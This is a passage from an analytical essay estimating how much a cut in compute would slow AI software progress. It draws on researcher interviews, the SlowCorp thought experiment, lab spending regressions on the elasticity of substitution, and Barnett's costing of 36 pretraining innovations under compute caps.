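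Replacing 2.5 with 4.4 would be a mistake, however, because the typical interview answer is very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland give it a 90% interval from 1.25 to 20. With that range, the same arithmetic gives slowdowns from about 1.7 times to about 11 times for a tenfold cut, even if the factors of 2 and 3 are exactly right. The calculation mainly shows that seemingly reasonable answers about extra labour and about missing compute can be inconsistent.

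The interviewees' answers are also sometimes inconsistent with one another. One expected three years of progress to take 0.3 years, a tenfold speed-up, but ten years of progress to take three or four years, a speed-up of only about threefold. Another expected a speed-up of 3 times over three years of progress and 5 to 10 times over ten years. Both patterns are possible, because easy discoveries could run out or cumulative improvements could make later work easier. But the two researchers disagreed about whether a shortage of compute relative to labour becomes more or less of a problem with time, and the effect of a lasting cut in compute depends on the answer.

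Interviewers also asked how much particular improvements would help, such as experiments without bugs or better choices about which ones to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland found that when they multiplied the answers together, the typical combined speedup was 14-fold, compared with 5-fold when the same people estimated the overall pace directly. The two figures need not match, because some improvements overlap and the separate estimates usually covered only the experimental part of a project. Still, a forecaster could take either number from the same interviews.

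The reasons people gave may be the most useful part of the interviews, because researchers can check them against particular methods and experiments more easily than they can check an estimate of overall speed. One person said that generative adversarial networks, an older technique for producing images, could fail at small scale but work at large scale. Another example was training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-2. If many important methods are like this, a lab with a tenth of the compute could not simply run every experiment at a tenth of the size. Others thought better planning could get much more out of the same chips.

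Forethought acknowledges that the sample was small and came from the interviewers' professional networks. It considers the answers most representative of people who expect fairly fast AI progress over the next decade. The interviewees at least had experience of frontier labs, which many respondents to the informal polls probably lacked.

### The SlowCorp thought experiment

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment about a company with worse staff than today's to try to make these intuitions more consistent. They compare three imaginary AI companies. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier lab, SlowCorp has fewer researchers and much less time, and AutomatedCorp represents a lab in which fast AI systems do all the research. All three have the same total compute, equivalent to running 10 million H100s for a year.

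| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier lab | Like a frontier lab that expanded fast | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

SlowCorp has one week, which is like a year in which everyone thinks about 50 times more slowly. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year, or roughly five weeks. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, with an even larger increase in staff. So anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped should also expect AutomatedCorp to be much faster than NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times faster.

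The argument is about automation, but it also implies an estimate of the effect of compute. If AutomatedCorp achieves 20 years' worth of NormalCorp's progress in 50 years of working time, it moves at 40% of NormalCorp's speed with a fiftieth of the chips and 50 times as many staff, who are also better. Greenblatt and Lifland say their numbers roughly correspond to an exponent of 0.3 for adding staff at that scale, so the extra people multiply output by about 3.2. Without them, the speed falls to about 12% of NormalCorp's. At a constant elasticity, that is a slowdown of about 3.4 times for a tenfold compute cut, and the slowdown would be larger if the staff's higher quality also helped. Someone who accepts both the 20-fold speed-up and a 2.5-fold slowdown from a tenfold cut would have to explain the difference, perhaps by arguing that extra staff add less.

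Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why making staff worse could matter more than making them better. People lose time when they start a job or switch tasks, and this takes up a larger share of a week than of a year. A few excellent researchers may matter more than a high average, and SlowCorp has none. Companies may also have balanced their spending on staff and chips, so any large departure from that balance does harm. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a farmer with a hundredth of the water harvests far less, but one with a hundred times as much harvests hardly any more.

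They doubt that the last point makes much difference. The compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet helped start the deep-learning boom, and 2025. They argue that research could hardly have continued through such a change if it worked only within a narrow range of ratios between staff and chips. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans but have the same chips. To the aliens, a human lab would look like AutomatedCorp looks to us. The step from the aliens' lab to a human lab should have a similar effect to the step from a human lab to AutomatedCorp, unless there is some specific reason to believe that gains stop at human speed.

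The history of compute growth may support this reply less than it seems to. Compute grew over more than a decade, so researchers, software and companies had time to adapt, whereas SlowCorp has to cope with the change at once. It has 625,000 H100s per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp, and only a week to use them, which is less time than a large training run normally takes. A present-day lab in that position would waste most of its chips. Greenblatt tells readers to ignore difficulties with running work in parallel, but it is hard to form an intuition about SlowCorp while ignoring them.

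A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would probably have built training runs that finish in a day and automated many of the choices that people now make by hand. It might also have developed reasoning models earlier, since they use chips to improve answers without requiring more researchers. It would still make less progress than NormalCorp, because it would have less labour. But SlowCorp looks hopeless in large part because its methods suit a different ratio of staff to chips, a problem AutomatedCorp doesn't have because it has 50 years to adjust. Few people can say with any confidence how well a company that had evolved under SlowCorp's conditions would do.

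The objection applies equally to polls about having a tenth of the compute. If the industry lost nine tenths of its chips tomorrow, disruption would cause part of the slowdown, although that part should shrink as labs reorganised. An industry that had always had less compute would not face this disruption, because it would never have built teams that depend on more. A respondent who pictures the sudden loss is therefore giving a poor answer about that industry.

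Researchers' intuitions also leave open which input is scarce. Progress may depend on experiments close to the size of the leading models of the day, and the number of those experiments has not grown much even though compute has. The seven orders of magnitude would then be weak evidence about whether labs can do without compute, since each increase also raised the compute needed for a useful experiment. One reply is that labs could choose to build smaller models and run many more experiments near that size, giving up some capability for faster learning. Which side is right depends on how well results from small experiments carry over to large models, and we can't determine that from intuitions about imaginary companies.

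### What kind of cut the answers describe

A forecaster who wants the slowdown factor for an industry-wide compute cut needs answers that cover every lab, a large reduction and a period of several years. None of the surveys or interviews covered all three together. Only the AI 2027 polls included a direct question about having a tenth of the present compute, and it concerned the respondent's own research and specified no duration. A researcher could reasonably answer for the next month, when old results would still be useful, or for the next five years.

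Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends with more relevant experience, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the eight answers they report are about how much faster research would go if every employee were as good as the best. The frontier figure for compute still comes from adjusting what six safety researchers said.

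Researchers' answers about their own projects are also hard to extend to a whole lab. If each researcher imagines keeping a tenth of their own chips, the average answer describes a lab that cuts every project equally. A real lab would probably cancel some projects and protect others. One of Forethought's interviewees thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, meaning that a few are far more valuable than the rest. Suppose the best ten out of 100 experiments that use equal compute produce 70% of a lab's progress. If the lab's compute were cut tenfold, it would lose only 30% of its progress if it could identify those ten in advance, but 90% on average if it chose at random.

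The answer for the lab therefore depends on how well managers can predict which experiments will succeed. One interviewee said that many people are already very good at choosing experiments, but that noise in the results limits how good anyone can become. An individual researcher may know a lot about their own project and still have little idea how often the lab picks the right project. Estimating the effect on the whole field is more complicated still. A researcher who loses chips can move to a topic that needs fewer, but if everyone moves, they may soon duplicate each other's work.

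Finally, respondents who take a question about their own compute literally are estimating the effect of a cut to one lab at most. If the correct answer to that question were a 2.5-fold slowdown, the illustrative spillover model from the previous section would imply an industry-wide slowdown of about 3.4 times when the shared pool of research has a weight of 0.25, and about 6.3 times when the weight is 0.5. Respondents who imagined the whole field losing compute have already included this effect, but the polls don't show which kind of cut respondents had in mind.

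## Comparing labs' spending and staff over time

AI companies' past spending provides evidence that doesn't rely on imagined scenarios. Each year a lab divides its research budget between chips and people, and over the past decade computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' time. If labs choose the cheapest way to do a given amount of research, their response to that price change shows how easily chips and researchers can replace each other. The growth rates of staff, chips and software can also show how much software progress a given amount of research produces.

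### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of chips to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to chips. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and those with σ below 1 are complements. The standard formula for studying this is the CES production function, named after its constant elasticity of substitution:

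R = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here R is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to their present levels. The weight a is the compute elasticity at the present mix of chips and staff. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas, and the compute elasticity stays the same however large the cut in compute.

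Suppose a is 0.5 and a lab loses 90% of its experiment compute. If σ is 2, research effort falls by a factor of 2.3, and the lab can restore it by employing 2.8 times as many researchers. If σ is 1, effort falls by a factor of 3.2, and the lab needs ten times as many researchers. If σ is 0.5, effort falls by a factor of 5.5, and even unlimited hiring could only bring it back to a fifth of its old level.

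A 1% cut would have almost the same effect in all three cases, but larger cuts would have different effects because the compute elasticity changes as compute shrinks. After the tenfold cut, the elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.24 if σ is 2, and rises to 0.91 if σ is 0.5. The six safety researchers who expected to lose more from a tenfold cut than they would gain from a tenfold increase were implicitly treating compute and labor as complements.

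### Estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They assumed that each lab buys whatever mix of chips and staff gives it the research it wants at the lowest cost. The CES formula then implies

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and labs respond by quadrupling their compute per employee, σ is 2. If they raise it by only 41%, σ is 0.5.

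Whitfill and Wu's data consist of 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, covering OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. For wages, they used the financial statements of DeepMind and early OpenAI, and filled the gaps from job postings and salary websites. They based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using.

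The regression gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. A σ that high would make chips and researchers strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, because a lab that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. Its input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how far results from smaller experiments carry over. The estimate of σ became −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero would mean that near-frontier experiments and researchers are almost perfect complements.

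The same history can produce both answers. Suppose wages stay constant over some period while the price of compute falls tenfold, staff grow tenfold, and both training compute and research compute grow 1,000-fold. Compute per employee has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 2.

But an experiment the size of a frontier training run now uses 1,000 times as much computation at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. The lab can still run only as many of these experiments as before, which is a tenth as many per employee. A 100-fold rise in price has led to a tenfold fall in use per employee, so σ is 0.5. The first calculation treats compute as an input that got cheaper and that labs bought in huge quantities, while the second treats frontier-sized experiments as an input whose use per employee fell much less than its price rose.

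Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
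| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

With a different calculation of compute prices, the first estimate falls to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, so the case for strong substitutes depends on how one measures the price of a chip. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is not quite right given this change. Standard errors that group observations by lab also tend to be too small when there are only four labs.

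The estimate for near-frontier experiments is more stable but has a weaker basis. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimate if it were the same factor every year, because the regression's constant would absorb it. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimates could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. In the invented example, if research compute had grown only 100-fold while training compute grew 1,000-fold, both methods would give a σ of exactly 1.

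Labs may also have bought more compute for reasons unrelated to its price. Over the same years, they learned that larger models work better, and investors gave them much more money. A regression that attributes the whole increase to cheaper chips overstates σ. Whitfill and Wu tried to address such problems by using local wages for skilled labour to isolate changes in relative prices that the labs did not cause. But local wages may have risen along with the labs' enthusiasm for scale, in which case using them would not remove this bias.

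Whitfill and Wu say the first version has somewhat better data. They also point out that adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first version were correct. This is evidence against the first version, but not evidence that the second is right.

In the second version, the effect of a compute cut depends on whether the lab shrinks its training runs. If a lab loses nine tenths of its experiment compute but keeps training models of the same size, it can run only a tenth as many near-frontier experiments, and its research effort falls almost tenfold. If it also shrinks its training runs tenfold, it can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, and its research effort doesn't fall. Its models would be weaker because they were trained with less compute, but it would keep finding improvements at the old pace. So strong complements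 would make a software intelligence explosion less likely, but an industry-wide compute cut wouldn't necessarily cripple research. The formula may understate the harm, though, because a lab trying to improve on existing models might still need experiments close to their size.

### How much progress the inputs bought

Neither regression includes a measure of AI progress. This avoids some of the spillover problems described earlier, but a slowdown factor can't be calculated from σ alone. Ho and Whitfill estimated the missing quantity, the returns to research (λ/β in the equation for software progress). Doubling research effort eventually doubles software quality if the returns are 1, and quadruples it if they are 2.

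When software improves at a constant rate, the equation implies that the returns equal the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort:

λ/β = g_A / [ε × g_K + (1−ε) × g_L]

Here ε is the compute elasticity, and g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of software, compute and staff. Ho and Whitfill used data on OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimated that compute grew 3.7× a year (1.3 in natural logarithms) and staff 2.3× (0.85). For software they used 3× a year (1.1), based on estimates of how quickly language models have become more efficient in their use of training compute.

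Ho and Whitfill estimated ε from compute's share of research spending rather than from research results, because a cost-minimising firm in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives a compute share of 59%. Counting only research staff, and including equity and a broader set of R&D costs, gives about 75%. They took the average, 0.67.

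Research effort then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, so the returns are 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96. In a software intelligence explosion the chips stay the same, so only the labour part of research effort would grow as software improved. With σ equal to 1, this multiplies the returns by 1 − 0.67, which leaves about 0.3, and the feedback loop dies out when the returns are below 1.

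By the same numbers, if compute stopped growing while staff continued to grow 2.3× a year, software progress would eventually slow from 3× a year to about 1.3×. If compute were instead cut tenfold, research effort would fall by a factor of 4.7 at an elasticity of 0.67, compared with 2.5 at the elasticity of 0.4 that forecasters derived from polls.

The gap between 4.7 and 2.5 depends partly on whether labs' budgets reflect what chips contribute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also treat shares of spending as elasticities. They note that even if a firm does not choose its inputs optimally, its spending still shows how valuable it believes they are. But the compute share may overstate ε. If labs cannot find as many good researchers as they want at current wages, they will spend less on staff than the value of staff would justify.

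The growth rate of software matters even more. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10× a year, at which the returns would be 2.0, or 0.66 with compute fixed. At 50× a year, the top of the essay's interval, the returns would be slightly above 1 even with compute fixed. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume a constant growth rate, and they consider the evidence for this weak because reasoning models may have sped up software progress.

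Cunningham and colleagues estimate returns of about 1, assuming that software, staff and experiment compute each grow about threefold a year. This provides little independent confirmation of Ho and Whitfill's estimate, because the inputs are similar and Whitfill co-authored both works. Cunningham and colleagues add that compute used to run AI research agents should also count as a research input, although almost no data on it exist. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If such agents are making research effort grow faster but software is not improving faster, returns are lower than the older figures suggest.

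### Research done elsewhere

A count of OpenAI's own chips and staff leaves out the research it uses from universities and other companies. Ho and Whitfill think this probably makes the estimated returns too low. Academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so the total research effort behind OpenAI's progress has grown more slowly than the 1.15 a year in their calculation. If half of that effort came from outside and grew at 0.3 a year, total effort would have grown at about 0.73 a year, and the estimated returns would be 1.5 instead of 0.96.

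Including rival labs could change the estimate in either direction. A lab founded in 2021 may have increased its staff and chips faster than OpenAI did. If the outside half of the effort had grown at 1.5 a year, the returns would be 0.83. Ho and Whitfill also mention that outside ideas may be much less useful than they look, because many may not work at the scale of frontier models.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on one company, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of the returns were above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with very wide intervals. All of these estimates fall below 1 when divided by three to hold compute fixed. But this method also has a spillover problem, since a count of language papers omits the computer vision research that produced residual connections. They conclude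 that little more can be learned from existing data of this kind and that the field now needs experiments.

### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Before anyone had estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI labs, forecasters borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited a study by Oberfield and Raval that put σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would stop a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in an essay for Forethought.

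He converts each value of ρ into a maximum speed, which is how many times faster software would improve if a lab had unlimited AI researchers but only its present chips. He sets a to 0.5. The last column of the table shows how far research effort would fall, by the same formula, if compute were cut tenfold.

| ρ | σ | Maximum speed with unlimited labour | Fall in effort after a tenfold compute cut |
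|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 5.5 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 4.1 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 3.6 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 3.4 times |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 3.2 times |

Davidson says economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed between about 2 and 100. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He argues that a lab with unlimited talent could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the failures early and optimise every part of its software. A washing-machine factory could not make most of these savings. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

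This argument rests on intuitions about superhuman researchers, which are no more reliable than those in the polls. Interviews with people at AI companies partially support it. The tenfold speed-up of software progress that Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred from the interviews fits a ρ of −0.2, but the fivefold speed-up of AI progress as a whole fits about −0.4. The answers varied too much to distinguish between the two values.

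Davidson also objects to using factory data at all. The studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to give a ρ closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to adjust in days or weeks. Human researchers who lost most of their chips would probably take much longer, so the effect of the loss would take longer to shrink to its long-run level.

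Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson replies that labs may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress apparently hasn't slowed as a result.

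That last point would be strong evidence if both of its claims were well established, but both are uncertain. The number of near-frontier experiments could have fallen worldwide while staying level at the leading labs, which raised their research budgets along with the size of their training runs. Staff also grew quickly, which could have hidden a slowdown in software progress. And if software progress is as poorly measured as Ho and Whitfill say, nobody can be sure that it didn't slow. If Davidson is right about the decline in experiments, it is also evidence against a constant ratio of research to training compute, which Whitfill and Wu's estimate of near-perfect complements depends on.

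Davidson argues that labs need only one way to improve AI without large experiments. They might extrapolate from small runs, build better software around existing models, or use models to generate their own training data. But he gives only a 10–40% chance that AI systems could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

The value of ρ matters less for a compute cut than this debate suggests. Raising ρ from −1 to 0 raises the maximum speed from 2 to infinity, but it only changes the fall in effort from a tenfold compute cut from a factor of 5.5 to a factor of 3.2. Within Davidson's preferred range, the compute share a matters more than ρ. With ρ at −0.2, the same cut reduces effort by a factor of 2.9 if a is 0.4 and by a factor of 5.2 if a is 0.67.

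### What labs would invent with fewer chips

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on substitution between labour and compute inconclusive. That judgement covers Whitfill and Wu's own estimates, whose two versions differ on whether larger training runs require larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also identify that question as open. Until somebody runs a proper experiment, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

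The paper's own calibration avoids choosing a value of σ. It estimates that, with no growth in human staff or compute, progress would accelerate only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score that combines many benchmarks) made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Taken at face value, that report implies a gain of only 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too generous. On these numbers, AI assistance would partly offset a freeze in staff and compute, but progress would still slow. They expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

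They also question whether one can separate software from training compute at all. Effective compute simply multiplies the two, so a tenfold cut in training compute has the same effect whatever methods a lab has. As an extreme alternative, they consider a world in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is software quality and T is training compute. If A and T start out equal, a tenfold cut in T lowers C 100-fold, because the lab loses nine tenths of its compute and can no longer use most of its software improvements. With T frozen, further software research achieves nothing.

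But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found so many scale-dependent innovations because they expected compute to keep growing. A lab that expected to stay small would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. If compute stayed scarce, researchers might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. The four labs' compute kept growing, so their spending records cannot show how productive that research would have been.

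## Listing past innovations and the compute each one needed

A lab's spending records combine successful and unsuccessful research. Another approach starts with methods known to work and adds up the compute used to develop each one. If most came from small experiments, an industry with few chips could perhaps have found them too.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations and the compute each one needed. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Each was used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers described their training in detail. Limiting the list to methods that developers used excludes ideas that researchers cited often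 but nobody adopted.

### How Barnett costed an innovation

Barnett took two numbers from the paper that introduced each innovation. One is the total FLOP for all the models trained in the paper, including minor variants. The other is the speed of the hardware, in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second).

The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, took little compute to develop. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced it, reports training every model on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The base model took 12 hours and the big model three and a half days. Multiplying the time by the number of chips and the speed of each gives 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the base model and 2.3 × 10^19 for the big one. The researchers also trained 18 variants of the base model to see which parts mattered. Barnett estimates 4 × 10^19 FLOP for the whole paper. Applying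 the paper's own method to the variants as well would give a total of about 9 × 10^19, probably because that method assumes the chips ran at nearly full speed. This twofold difference hardly matters in a list whose measurable entries differ in compute by a factor of up to about 200,000.

The entry that used the most compute is multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several upcoming tokens at once. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, a common approximation that *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) checks against a more detailed count. Each model therefore took about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times Barnett's figure for all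 the Transformer experiments. Nine more models of the same size, trained on less code, bring the total to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Barnett estimates 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP for the whole paper, which also includes smaller models and models trained on ordinary text.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers only had to check that the output stayed the same and the speed improved, though this often required many chips. ZeRO, a way of dividing the data structures used in training among chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s, but only briefly.

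### What the caps would have allowed

Among innovations that used significant compute, FLOP per innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×). Hardware speed grew 2.1× a year. Barnett summarises this as a doubling every year. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Frontier training runs have grown even faster, by about 5× a year since 2020. If both trends are right, the experiments behind a typical innovation have been shrinking relative to the largest models. This somewhat supports Davidson's suggestion that labs can learn from ever smaller experiments, at least for publishing an idea.

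Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under each of two compute caps. The first was the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The second was the hardware speed of eight H100s. About half of the innovations would have been possible under either cap. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow software progress dramatically.

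The GPT-2 cap looks much tighter when the entries are sorted by date.

| Date of innovation | Entries | Entries within GPT-2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022 | 7 | 4 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The cap would have blocked every innovation from 2024. Barnett accepts that a fixed cap gets stricter over time. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses significant compute will need about 10^24 FLOP, 500 times the GPT-2 cap, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those higher levels might slow progress by then.

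The recent entries may exaggerate the trend, however. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, so an idea published that year had only months to get into a released model. DeepSeek and Meta could adopt their own large-scale work immediately, and they developed six of the eight entries from 2024 while building these models or their predecessors. An idea that needed little compute, published in 2024 and adopted by labs in 2026, would not be on the list. Labs with plenty of chips also had little reason to save compute, so they may have used far more than the innovations required.

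The hardware result is based on less data. Barnett found no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, including all eight from 2024 and most of the ones that needed a lot of compute. Of the remaining 23, 14 fit within eight H100s, including one exactly at the limit. Under a hardware cap, researchers can also do more computation by running experiments for longer. At a quarter of their top speed, eight H100s would take about 12 days to do as much computation as GPT-2's training, and about six years to do as much as the multi-token prediction experiments.

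An industry with fewer chips would face both caps at once. Seven of the 21 innovations within the GPT-2 cap used more hardware than eight H100s, mostly to test ways of splitting a model's training across many chips. That leaves 14 of the 36, or 39%, within both caps. Losing some of these methods would matter less, though, because a lab with eight chips has little use for a method that coordinates thousands.

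### What half the innovations are worth

Even if half the innovations would have survived, losing the other half could be a large loss. Suppose each innovation multiplies efficiency by the same factor, and the blocked ones are never found or replaced. Software that would have improved 10× a year would then improve only 3.2×, the square root of 10. Software progress would go at half speed, which is close to what forecasters expect from a tenfold compute cut. Barnett would answer that the count overstates the damage because researchers under a cap would find ways to do the same work with less compute. That is reasonable, but it depends on how researchers would behave, which can't be confirmed from the 36 papers.

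Some innovations were also more valuable than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older architecture to the Transformer, which fits easily under the GPT-2 cap. The other was the discovery, in work on a model called Chinchilla, that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they trained on. The Chinchilla experiments used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, about 50 times the cap. If the estimate is right, whether a Chinchilla study with less compute would have worked matters more than whether the cap allows 18 or 21 of the other entries.

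The Chinchilla research might well have succeeded with less compute. Its goal was to find the best way to divide compute between model size and data, and a team with less compute could have looked for the same pattern in smaller models. That team would have been less sure that the pattern continued at large scale, but it would also have had no large models to apply it to.

Gloeckle and colleagues found that multi-token prediction made their small models worse at programming and helped only the larger ones, which they think is probably why other researchers had overlooked it. A team that could train only small models would have seen worse results and dropped the idea. Barnett suggests that future work estimate the compute-equivalent gain of each innovation. Any such estimate would have to specify the scale at which it applies.

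### The search and the second test

Barnett's totals leave out most failed experiments because papers seldom report them. Barnett therefore calls the totals a lower bound on the compute that went into each innovation. An innovation may have required less compute than its total, since a more careful team might have used less.

This omission changes the count only moderately, because the innovations' compute requirements vary so widely. If each project used ten times the compute reported in its paper, the number of innovations within the GPT-2 cap would fall from 21 to 15, assuming that the nine negligible ones stay negligible. If each used 100 times as much, 12 would remain.

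But this adjustment covers only the false starts within successful projects, not the projects that produced nothing, which may have used much more compute. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars by assuming that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's top speed and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. At those rates, the experiments behind all 36 innovations, about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would cost between $2 million and $8 million. By comparison, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and MiniMax, a far smaller company, spent $141 million in a year.

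Some of that money paid for final training runs, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Even so, the gap is hard to explain if frontier research consists mainly of experiments like those in the 36 papers. Labs may spend a great deal on ideas that fail, or on large tests of ideas that already look good. They may also have reached the point where extra experiments achieve little, but run them anyway because they have the money. If compute became scarce, labs could cut this third kind of spending with little harm to their research, but not the first two.

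Large tests probably account for a good part of the compute that innovations need, since labs have to check even borrowed methods in their own much larger models. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing how well an innovation works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run.

Barnett acknowledges that validation at scale may often take much more compute than the original work, and his list contains one direct comparison. Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to complete a gap in a text using what comes after it as well as before. The original experiments, published in 2022, used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Two years later, DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 30% more, in the paper that Barnett lists as the method's validation. This case is unusual because the original experiments were already large. The ratio could be far higher for an idea that started in small models.

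Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, for which memory wasn't a serious problem, so its benefits weren't obvious until models grew. Llama 3 uses a generalised version from 2023 called grouped-query attention, and Barnett's entry covers only the experiments in the 2023 paper. Barnett acknowledges that the method ignores the earlier research behind each innovation. In this case, the earlier experiments probably took little compute. Building models large enough to need the idea took much more, and no paper on attention would include that compute.

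Barnett could pick out 36 useful methods because Meta and DeepSeek, which had large clusters for testing ideas, had already chosen them from a much larger number of published ones. An industry under the GPT-2 cap might have produced many of the same papers without knowing which of them to believe.

### Research outside the list

Barnett's list includes only published innovations, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret. Barnett acknowledges that these private innovations may have needed more compute, because the companies work at the largest scales. Others may be small tricks that took almost no compute to find. Outsiders cannot tell which kind is more common. Open developers also bias the list, because they know their own work best and tend to cite it. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

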